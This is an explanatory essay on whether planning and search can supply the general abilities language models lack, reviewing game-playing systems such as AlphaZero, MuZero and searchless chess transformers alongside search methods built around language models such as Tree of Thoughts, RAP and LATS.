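# Whether explicit planning and search can give language models the general abilities they lack

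## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent prose, answer questions in most fields of study and produce working software. Yet many researchers hold that they fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A common explanation is that language models do not plan. In December 2023, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard said that you could really see "this planning piece" was missing, in a remark recorded by Willison (2023). This explanation is appealing because computer scientists have written programs that plan and search for more than half a century, so if planning is the missing part, they already know a good deal about how to build it.

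But "planning is missing" can mean several things, and a result that refutes one of them may leave another untouched.

### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network, a long series of numerical operations whose settings (the weights) developers adjust by training on examples. In basic training, the network learns to predict text. It receives a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers usually follow basic training with further training on sample answers, people's ratings or tasks with a checkable result.

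A forward pass is one run of the network through its fixed number of layers, and it produces one token. The depth of computation per token is therefore the same whether the question is two plus two or the best route for forty trucks. A model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a thousand tokens of working give it a thousand passes and a place to keep partial results. *o1 a technical primer* recounts that Kojima and colleagues greatly improved the performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, just by asking it to explain its reasoning step by step.

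A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. OpenAI released the first model it described this way, o1, in September 2024. Its answers improved with more computation during both training and answering (the latter is called test-time compute). *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares such built-in chains of thought to System 2, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. The comparison is of how the two look from outside, and OpenAI had not published the method behind o1.

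### A planning problem

Computer science has a standard definition of a planning problem: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the state each action leads to, a starting state and a goal.

A package in Paris has to reach London, and the truck that will carry it is in Calais. A state records where the truck and the package are. The actions are loading, unloading, driving between neighbouring towns and taking the ferry between Calais and Dover. Each action has preconditions and effects. Loading, for example, requires the truck and the package to be in the same town, and afterwards the package moves with the truck. The shortest plan has six steps: drive to Paris, load, drive to Calais, take the ferry to Dover, drive to London, unload. The first step takes the truck away from London, so a planner that always chose the action bringing the truck closest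 to London would instead take the ferry to Dover without the package.

The work of finding such a plan grows quickly with its length. With *b* choices at each of *d* steps there are *b*^*d* possible sequences, so ten choices over six steps give a million sequences, and ten choices over twelve steps give a million million. Many sequences lead to the same state, so a program can save work by recording the states it has already visited. With four towns, the truck can be in four places and the package in five (a town or the truck), which makes 20 states, and such a program will solve the problem at once. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of packages, and with ten packages there are 4 × 5^10 states, about 39 million.

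*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses the same abstraction for software agents: a plan is a path through a graph, for instance a chain of tools that together fulfil a user's request. Real tasks are harder because nobody hands over the graph. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, separated two demands in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. A planner needs knowledge of the actions, their preconditions and their effects, and it must then assemble that knowledge into a plan that can actually run, with no step undoing what another step needs. He argued that many papers crediting language models with planning had found the knowledge and mistaken it for the plan. A "wedding plan" can read perfectly well if nobody intends to carry it out. (He wanted to leave the second demand to external programs that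 check what the model proposes.)

### Planning, search and habit

Planning means choosing actions by considering their predicted consequences. Search means generating alternatives and comparing them. The two usually occur together, but either can occur with little or none of the other. A dispatcher plans with hardly any search when he thinks through one route, finds that it works and takes it. A program does a crude search when it samples forty answers to an arithmetic question and returns the most frequent one, but it doesn't predict the consequences of any action.

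Search can also be run by a separate program or by the model itself. In explicit search, the program stores the alternatives and decides which to extend. The best-known method is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions, scores where they end up and uses the scores to direct later tries. In internal planning, the model does the work in its activations during a forward pass or in its chain of thought. *o1 a technical primer* interprets o1 as an internal planner that reinforcement learning had made better at implicit search. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* likewise argues that o1 expands no tree of reasoning steps and that whatever "search" it involves happens in training. Both were outsiders' reconstructions of a secret system. A chain of thought that tries one approach, abandons it and tries another looks like search, but no program guarantees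 that the model will return to the abandoned approach if it has to, or that it won't try the same thing twice.

A reader's comment on the primer helps clarify the planning problem a reasoning model faces. The state is the text so far, an action is a further piece of text, and the transition rule is to append it. A reward arrives at the end if a checker accepts the answer. This transition rule is never wrong, but predictions about the truck's journey can be, since a model can append "the ferry leaves at noon" whether or not there is a ferry. A system might therefore search its own text very well and still predict the world badly.

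Action can be model-free or model-based. The "model" here is a world model, which is anything that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A driver who turns left at a junction because left has always worked is acting from habit, which is model-free. Consulting a mental map instead is model-based, and it lets the driver work out another route when the usual road is closed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and to Edward Tolman's 1948 report that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

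Researchers disagree on whether language models have a world model. Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that they can't in principle, and proposed a different architecture. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes a middle position, that current agents contain pieces of a world model scattered across prompts, weights, tools and controlling code, where they are hard to inspect and update. Success on familiar tasks won't settle the disagreement, because habit and planning can produce the same action.

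### Three versions of the claim

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is a forum post about language models' failures at planning and at unfamiliar puzzles. It discusses whether the limitation is real, whether larger models will overcome it, and, if they won't, whether surrounding software can. People who agree that early language models planned badly still disagree about the rest.

The boldest version of the claim is that planning is the main missing part and that adding it will be enough. Gao (2020) set out an early recipe in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, months after GPT-3 appeared. He argued that a model trained to predict text improves first by learning grammar and spelling. Once it has those nearly right, it can improve further only by getting logic, human behaviour and the world right, so a good enough text predictor must contain a world model. To turn the model into an agent,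 he proposed asking it what one could do in a given situation and how much reward a sequence of actions would bring, then running Monte Carlo tree search over the answers. Gao called this a concrete path to "proto-AGI" with a non-negligible chance of working. He also called it a thought experiment, said GPT-3 was not good enough at modelling the world, and thought the assumption most likely to fail was that bigger models would be. A 2024 essay, *AI Search The Bitter-er Lesson*, was more optimistic, arguing that giving large models search, in the sense of an ability to think for longer, might change AI's trajectory and allow the automation of AI research to start soon.

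A more cautious version of the claim holds that planning is necessary but that other parts are missing too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, took this position in a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He expected to need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He was open to hybrids that join neural networks to tree search, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did, and he thought that planning over years would need world models. He did not rule out that scaling existing methods would be enough, though he leaned against it, and he was sure that large models would be a key component of the final system. Newport, in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, also wanted planning programs alongside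 language models, and thought that combining different kinds of system cleverly matters more than making one of them larger.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes much further, asserting that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization or reliability. The claim about planning is hard to reconcile with *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, which says that studies consistently find models without reinforcement learning fail at planning problems, while o1 can solve them, though how it does so remains unclear.

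In the remaining version, training produces planning, so nobody needs to add a planner. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the general argument to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he has believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of broad and good data, long training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. He said that pre-training and reinforcement learning, together with the learning that models do within a single long context, "may just be enough". His view implies that a separate planner is unnecessary, though he was not offering a theory of planning. He also had a small doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, and his first example was planning a mission to Mars.

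Noam Brown, a researcher on o1, said in 2024 that his team had been working out how to get the model to do things like correct its errors and back out of dead ends, and that the model figured these out on its own. One commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warned against reading much into isolated sentences from OpenAI's launch post, whose purpose was marketing. The o1 team was also more guarded about the future than the enthusiasts were. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with them, they saw an important step toward AGI but an unclear path beyond it.

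These positions overlap more than their holders' rhetoric suggests. According to the primer, search had been one of the last hard barriers to AGI, and training had just removed it. This combines the boldest version's view of what models lacked with Brown's view of how they could gain it. Whether planning is enough and where it has to come from are separate questions that need different evidence. A system that planned very well but could not retain what it learned the day before would count against the idea that planning is enough. On the second question, it would help to know whether trained models, with no search program around them, can solve new problems that a short classical planner handles easily.

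### What search would have to supply

Lists of what language models lack vary and tend to be somewhat vague. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists memory, continuous learning and possibly judgement and insight, but says its author doesn't really know what is missing, only that something is. Six abilities come up often enough to be worth testing one at a time.

Search supplies an ability if a system has the ability with search and lacks it without, given the same weights and information. A test of this has to rule out two other explanations. The gain might come from extra computation alone, so the fair comparison is with a model that uses the same amount of computation on a simpler method, such as taking a majority vote among its answers. Or the answer might come from whoever judges the candidate answers, as when a person who knows the solution keeps prompting until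 the model reaches it. The gain should also carry over to tasks the search program wasn't designed for, since the dispute is about general intelligence.

- Multi-step planning. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), models including OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking made illegal moves and went round in circles on a puzzle with eight sliding tiles. Search supplies this ability if the system reaches goals in unfamiliar problems that the model fails alone. If the program holds the rules and does all the comparing, the combined system can plan, but the model still can't.
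- Reliability over long tasks. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, finishes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. Search would have to catch errors and back out of them, so that success falls more slowly as tasks lengthen. Where a step is irreversible, it would have to foresee the error instead.
- Handling novelty. Here search counts if it combines known actions into a solution that the model would not have written by itself. It cannot choose an action that never appears among the candidates.
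- Lasting memory. Kantrowitz put it to Hassabis that the models have a "goldfish brain": they can look things up, but the underlying model does not change. Search that throws away its results when the answer is done does nothing for this. If a separate file preserves them, the file is the memory.
- Learning from experience. Patel's example is a video editor who, six months into the job, has picked up the audience's tastes and his own. Search would need to leave the system better at the next task, not just the present one. When developers train a model on the results of earlier searches, the search has supplied the lessons and the training has done the learning.
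- Judgement, the ability to tell a good option from a bad one where no rule decides. This is the awkward case, because search consumes judgement: something has to score the alternatives before a program can compare them. It could be said to supply some if its final choices were better than the scorer's first impressions, for example because it followed each option far enough ahead for the outcome to become plain.

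## How search raises playing strength in games

The strongest evidence that search improves AI systems comes from games, and people who expect search to transform language models usually have games in mind. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program, which combined neural networks with tree search, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. DeepMind's later programs started from random play, learned without any human games and became even stronger.

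Most of the results below are Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four, and a lead of 400 to about ten in eleven. Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, so a program rated 2,900 in one experiment may be weaker than one rated 2,700 in another.

### Monte Carlo tree search

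*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies AlphaZero to chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero's single neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The move probabilities make the network a proposer, the part of a planning system that suggests actions, and the value makes it a checker, the part that judges them. The world model is the rules of the game, which the programmers wrote in.

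Monte Carlo tree search combines these parts by running many short simulations. Each simulation selects moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds that position to the tree, and the network evaluates it. The program then updates every move along the path, adding one to its visit count and including the new value in its average result. It reverses the value's sign at alternate moves because a good position for one player is bad for the other. The method is called "Monte Carlo" because older programs evaluated a position by playing semi-random games from it to the end, whereas AlphaZero uses its network instead.

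The selection step decides where the effort goes. In position *s*, the program takes the move *a* with the highest score under this rule:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it before any search (its prior), N is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the sum of N over all moves from the same position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores.

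Suppose there are two legal moves. Move A has a prior of 0.8, nine visits and an average result of 0.1. Move B has a prior of 0.2, no visits and an average that starts at 0. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/10 = 0.34, and B scores 0 + 0.2 × 3/1 = 0.60. The next simulation tries B, even though its prior is only a quarter of A's.

If the search evaluates B's new position at 0.3, B's score rises to about 0.62 and the search tries B again immediately. If it evaluates the position at −0.5, B's score falls to about −0.18. Provided A's average stays at 0.1, the search then won't try B a second time until the two moves have 51 visits between them. The rule never permanently discards a move, which matters in games where a sacrifice looks terrible at first and wins several moves later.

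When the simulations run out, AlphaZero chooses its move by visit count. A good proposer makes this search very economical. In chess AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. (Some chess programmers objected to the match conditions, including a fixed minute per move, so the exact margin deserves less weight than the difference in positions examined.)

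### How the network learns from the search

AlphaZero trains its network on the moves its search chooses, so the search also improves its play in later games. Search used only to choose moves, without this training, doesn't make the player any better at the next game.

Suppose the network gives B a prior of 0.2, and after 800 simulations B has 600 of the visits. The search is in effect recommending B with a probability of 0.75, and that becomes the training target. The program also records who eventually won the game. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

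(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where *z* is the game's actual result, *v* is the value the network predicted, π is the search's distribution over moves and *p* is the network's. (The full formula has a further term that penalises large weights.) The first part pulls the value towards real outcomes, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards what the search preferred. Next time, the network will favour B before any search begins, so the search can spend its simulations further ahead. Researchers call this loop expert iteration, the name that Anthony, Tian and Barber gave it in 2017. Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, as becoming "its own teacher".

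*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that the first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, using 1,600 simulations per move. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day. Imitation had taught the network the moves experts usually make, and search could find better ones. Because language models also begin with imitation, this result is a large part of why researchers hoped a similar loop of search and training would work for them.

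The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), can search without being given the rules of the game. It uses three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are good and what the likely outcome is. The tree search runs entirely on these predictions. Training does not make the hidden state resemble a board, because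 the program needs to predict only what matters for choosing a move.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari video games, extra search at play time improved play only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. The network already played well with a single simulation. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari and that the network had already learned the benefits of search during training. The second explanation is consistent with a test on Ms. Pac-Man, in which a version trained without search learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Search during training can therefore add much to a system's skill even when more search at play time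 adds little.

### How much search adds

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's trained network with and without search. When the program played the network's most probable move, it had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. The network was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the search at play time. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though Elo predictions are unreliable over such large gaps. Even without search, the network was only slightly weaker than the 2015 AlphaGo, which used search to beat the European champion.

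The two players did not use equal amounts of computation, however, because a search runs the network thousands of times for each move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far computation during play can replace computation during training. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search, so a network with a 10-node search could match one with a tenth of the training and a 150-node search.

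Jones was surprised by the rate at which search could replace training, since he had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play. His explanation was that search has to improve play only in the current position, while training has to improve it across the whole range of positions. The trade has limits, because a search needs at least one node and each network's strength eventually levelled off as its search grew. Jones also cautioned that other games might behave differently from Hex, which has very simple rules.

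Poker adds hidden cards, which make a position's value harder to define. The value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would bet with, since an opponent who knows he bets only with strong hands will fold. MuZero does not directly handle such games. Noam Brown, who later worked on o1, built a poker program called Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. It computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then used search during play to work out the rest of the hand in finer detail. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program, extended the approach to six players.

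In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The comparison has done much to popularise test-time compute, but it comes from one game and from programs that had previously used almost no search. At the rate Jones found in Hex, matching a 100,000-fold increase in training would take roughly a 760,000-fold increase in search, so the poker figure is a poor guide to how much search helps elsewhere.

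### Strong chess without search at play time

A chess program can also play very well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights). The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. In fast games against humans on the website Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. It couldn't have done this by memory, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

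But the network's training data came from Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish score every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The network learned to approximate in one step the scores that Stockfish had found by searching.

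It did not learn everything. In a tournament between programs, the network rated 2,299 and the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data rated 2,711. The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine on the same principles, with and without their search:

| Program | Move probabilities only | Value estimates only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
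| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search raised each program's rating by over 400 points, even compared with the better of its searchless versions. AlphaGo Zero gained far more from search, but the games and the amounts of search differ, and frequent draws narrow the gaps between chess ratings.

The transformer's failures at the end of a game are more informative than its ratings. Its training data scored a forced win in three moves and a forced win in five as the same 100 per cent chance of winning, so nothing in the data favoured the shorter one. The transformer also had no memory of its previous move, so it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by having Stockfish, a search engine, choose among the top moves when all of them looked certain to win, so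 their searchless player still relied on search in the positions where it needed to follow a plan through.

Later searchless players also learned from search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 to label its data. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level in a single forward pass but was trained through self-play with tree search. The closest to an exception in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that learned chess from game records in its training text. It reached a rating of 1,755 against bots on Lichess, compared with 2,299 for the 270-million-parameter transformer.

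A model can therefore benefit from search without searching when it makes a decision, but something must still produce the better answers it learns from. Ruoss and colleagues add that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data, whereas AlphaZero's training loop has no outside engine to limit it.

### Language models inside game-playing systems

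Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A program must use ordinary language to play it with people, as Meta's Cicero did in 2022. Cicero's planning component used the board and the conversation to predict the other players' moves and choose its own. It passed these moves to a language model, which wrote messages to fit them, and other programs filtered out bad messages. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

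A program that trains only against itself, as AlphaZero did, may settle on conventions that no human partner shares, so Meta's team, which included Brown, penalised Cicero's planner for straying too far from how people play. Cicero was an advance in combining language with strategy, but it did not show that the language model could plan, because a separate component chose the moves.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) had the model do more of the work. They trained MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer with the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, on text records of chess, Hex, Connect Four and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. MAV could write out the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each. Because one network served as world model, proposer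 and checker, the tree search in the chess experiments did not need a separate game engine. If the model wrote something malformed, the program gave that branch a value of minus infinity and searched other branches.

MAV's estimated chess rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3,209 with 2,000. These estimates are measured against ratings for fast chess, and Schultz and colleagues warn that the version with search would be too slow for such games, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than the absolute ratings.

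The researchers also trained a version of the model to do the search itself. The training examples were small search trees written out as text, showing the moves considered, the replies and the values passed back to the starting position. Given a new position, the model wrote its own tree and chose a move in a single response. In one example, it initially rated a move that did not win as the best. After writing out the three leading options one step further, it switched to a capture that was the only winning move. The model played better when it wrote larger trees, and its trees had the shape specified in the prompt in 99.6 per cent of about 6,000 test positions.

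This is good evidence that a language model's architecture can carry out a search in text, but much weaker evidence about chatbots. MAV learned only from game data, took its values from existing game engines, and cannot hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to adding natural language but left open how to build a comparable value function for general conversation.

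### General-purpose models at the chessboard

General-purpose models have no such preparation, and for most of 2025 they played badly. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025), several dozen models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models won 45.4 per cent of their games on average, and the others won 0.7 per cent. Most of the difference had little to do with deep strategy, because the models without reasoning training lost 72 per cent of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for instance by repeatedly offering invalid moves. Most of their remaining games were draws.

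Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won every game. At the low setting, o3 rated about 758 against a chess engine of adjustable strength, the highest of the models Kolasani and colleagues rated this way. This is slightly above the average player on the website Chess.com and far below a master. Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved some models' scores against the random player by up to 20 per cent. At medium effort, o4-mini made a serious blunder on 4 per cent of its moves, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, which had no reasoning training. These comparisons support the view that longer deliberation improves play, although the reasoning models were also trained differently from the others.

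Ranking language models against each other shows progress but not how well the best one plays. o3 won a 2025 chess contest for language models on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle. According to Chessdom, the models received only text and had no tools or help in checking whether their moves were legal. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presents such games as tests of long-horizon planning. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's rankings for chess, poker and the deception game Werewolf. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports no known case of a language model reaching competition-level chess by reasoning in language. It cites a chess-engine rating list that puts Stockfish at 3,652 and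 Leela at 3,444. None of these tests included the strongest general models of autumn 2026, so they are weak evidence about what those models can do.

In October 2026, Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released Queen, which joins a Leela chess network to a small language model. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a system that plays at grandmaster level and explains its choices in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) points out that the strength comes from the chess network, which rated 2,987 alone, while the combined system rated 2,697 and the language model without the network rated 514. The last figure may understate the language model's ability, because the model could have come to depend on the network during training. Joining the two added explanations but lowered playing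 strength by nearly 300 points compared with the chess network alone.

### What games provide and most tasks do not

Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can compute the exact position after any thirty-move line of play. It cannot predict the course of a negotiation or a software project that precisely. A system can learn a world model instead of being given the rules, as MuZero did, but MuZero's main Atari version used 20 billion frames of play, and extra search helped it less in Atari than in Go.

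Games also end with an undisputed result. AlphaZero's estimates of unfinished positions can be wrong, but training on the results of millions of finished games corrects them. No rule determines whether a business plan has succeeded, and its results may take years to arrive and depend on much besides the plan.

Chess also has far fewer options at each step than language does. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means considering at most about 810,000 sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible sequences after two tokens. A program can make the tree smaller by searching over whole sentences or steps of an argument, but then it can consider only the candidates that the model writes. AlphaZero starts with a complete list of legal moves, so its selection rule can eventually reach even a move that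 its network rates very poorly.

A program can also lose a game with no consequence beyond the computer time used. AlphaGo Zero could lose to itself millions of times and start each new game from an empty board. A company can't negotiate the same contract millions of times, because the supplier would remember the earlier attempts. Programming is closer to a game, because a system can run code in an isolated environment, see it fail and start again, as long as the tests check what the user wanted.

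## Search procedures built around a language model

A chess program gets its positions and legal moves from the rules of the game. Text has no such rules, so anyone who wants to search over it must decide what counts as a position, what counts as a move and how to score an unfinished answer.

As with a reasoning model, the state is usually the text so far. An action adds a piece of working, which *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls a thought. A thought might be one word of a crossword, a line of arithmetic or a plan for a short essay. It has to be small enough for the model to write several good and different versions, but large enough to judge, which a single token usually isn't. The value is an estimate of how promising the working looks. Game programs get this estimate from hand-written rules or a trained network, while Yao and colleagues prompted the language model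 for it.

### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search program prompts the model for possible first operations, and the proposals include 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.

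The program then asks the model whether each set of remaining numbers can reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". To decide, the model tries a few combinations and uses common sense about size (1, 2 and 3 are too small). The program collects three ratings per candidate and keeps the five best candidates. No combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, so accurate ratings would eliminate that candidate. From 6, 9 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9, and these can't make 24. It might also propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. The last step is 6 × 4 = 24.

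Yao and colleagues ran this procedure in May 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 100 relatively hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One chain of thought | 4% | about 67 | under $0.01 |
| Majority vote among 100 chains | 9% | about 6,700 | about $0.47 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

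"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains is correct, which assumes a perfect judge to pick the right one. Tree of Thoughts still did better. The tree search reportedly used fewer tokens of every kind than the 100 chains but cost more, which is impossible if both were charged the same token prices, so the search cost somewhere between slightly less and about 60 per cent more than the chains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 states per puzzle with four model calls for each, or about 280 calls.

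The tree search does better than repeated attempts because it can discard a bad first step before building on it. About 60 per cent of the chains of thought had already failed after the first operation, often within three words such as "4 + 9". If a single chain had the same 4 per cent chance of solving every puzzle, 100 independent chains would have solved about 98 per cent of them. They solved 49 per cent, so a chain must have had almost no chance of solving many of the puzzles, even over repeated attempts.

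The Game of 24 is easy for an ordinary computer program, which can try all of the at most 3,888 sequences of operations for four numbers in a fraction of a second. The experiment shows that search using GPT-4's own ratings helped the model solve a puzzle it was bad at.

On tasks that GPT-4 already did well, search added little. A simplified version of the method raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 86 to 90 per cent, and on a set of general-knowledge questions from 82 to 83. In a writing task, some of the paper's authors compared passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the tree search's version in 41 cases out of 100 and the chain of thought's in 21. But when GPT-4 revised its own draft up to five times without tree search, its passages scored 7.67 out of 10 for coherence, against 7.56 for the tree search. GPT-4 gave these scores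 itself, so neither they nor the small difference between them is strong evidence.

### Predicted and observed consequences

Moving a block or running a program may have a less obvious result than subtracting 4 from 10, and the two best-known variants of Tree of Thoughts differ mainly in how they determine such results.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, presented Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a method that uses one language model both to propose actions and to predict the state each action leads to. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which branches to extend. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a program lists the legal moves and the model predicts how each would change the stacks. The score of a move combines the probability the model gives it with the number of goal conditions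 the predicted state meets.

In one problem, a plain chain of thought began by putting the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but made another impossible to reach. RAP made the same mistake in its early attempts, then backtracked and found a working plan. Across 201 problems needing up to six moves, LLaMA-33B, a fairly small model from Meta, solved 64 per cent with RAP, while GPT-4 solved about 48 per cent with a chain of thought. On the six-move problems, however, the two were almost level, at 42 and 40 per cent. With a larger Llama model and plans of up to 12 moves, RAP's success rate fell from 67 per cent on the two-move problems to 9 per cent on the 12-move problems. The same model solved none of the 12-move problems with a chain of thought.

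RAP gained much less on maths. On GSM8K, a majority vote among ten chains of thought got 46.8 per cent of answers right, while RAP with ten iterations got 48.6 per cent. Pooling the answers from RAP's different branches raised this to 51.6 per cent. Since each iteration involves several proposals and predictions, RAP probably used more computation than the vote. In a word problem, the model had to invent the next sub-question and judge for itself whether it was useful, whereas in Blocksworld the program supplied the legal moves and could measure progress by comparing the blocks with the goal.

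RAP's score depends partly on the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often do not reveal. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) had to replace that part of the score for this reason.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, a method that instead carries out actions and observes the results. For programming problems, LATS has the model write five candidate programs at a time and runs them against tests the model also wrote. The test results become part of the state. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which it can read on later attempts. LATS searches for up to eight rounds, then submits the highest-scoring program to the real tests.

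On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LATS raised GPT-3.5's success rate to 83.8 per cent. RAP reached 63.1 per cent, Tree of Thoughts 54.4, and Reflexion, which revises one attempt at a time using the same kind of feedback, 68.1. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7 per cent and Reflexion 91.0, so Reflexion achieved most of the improvement over GPT-4's unaided 80.1 per cent without searching a tree. The smaller gap doesn't prove that better models need search less, because scores were already close to the maximum.

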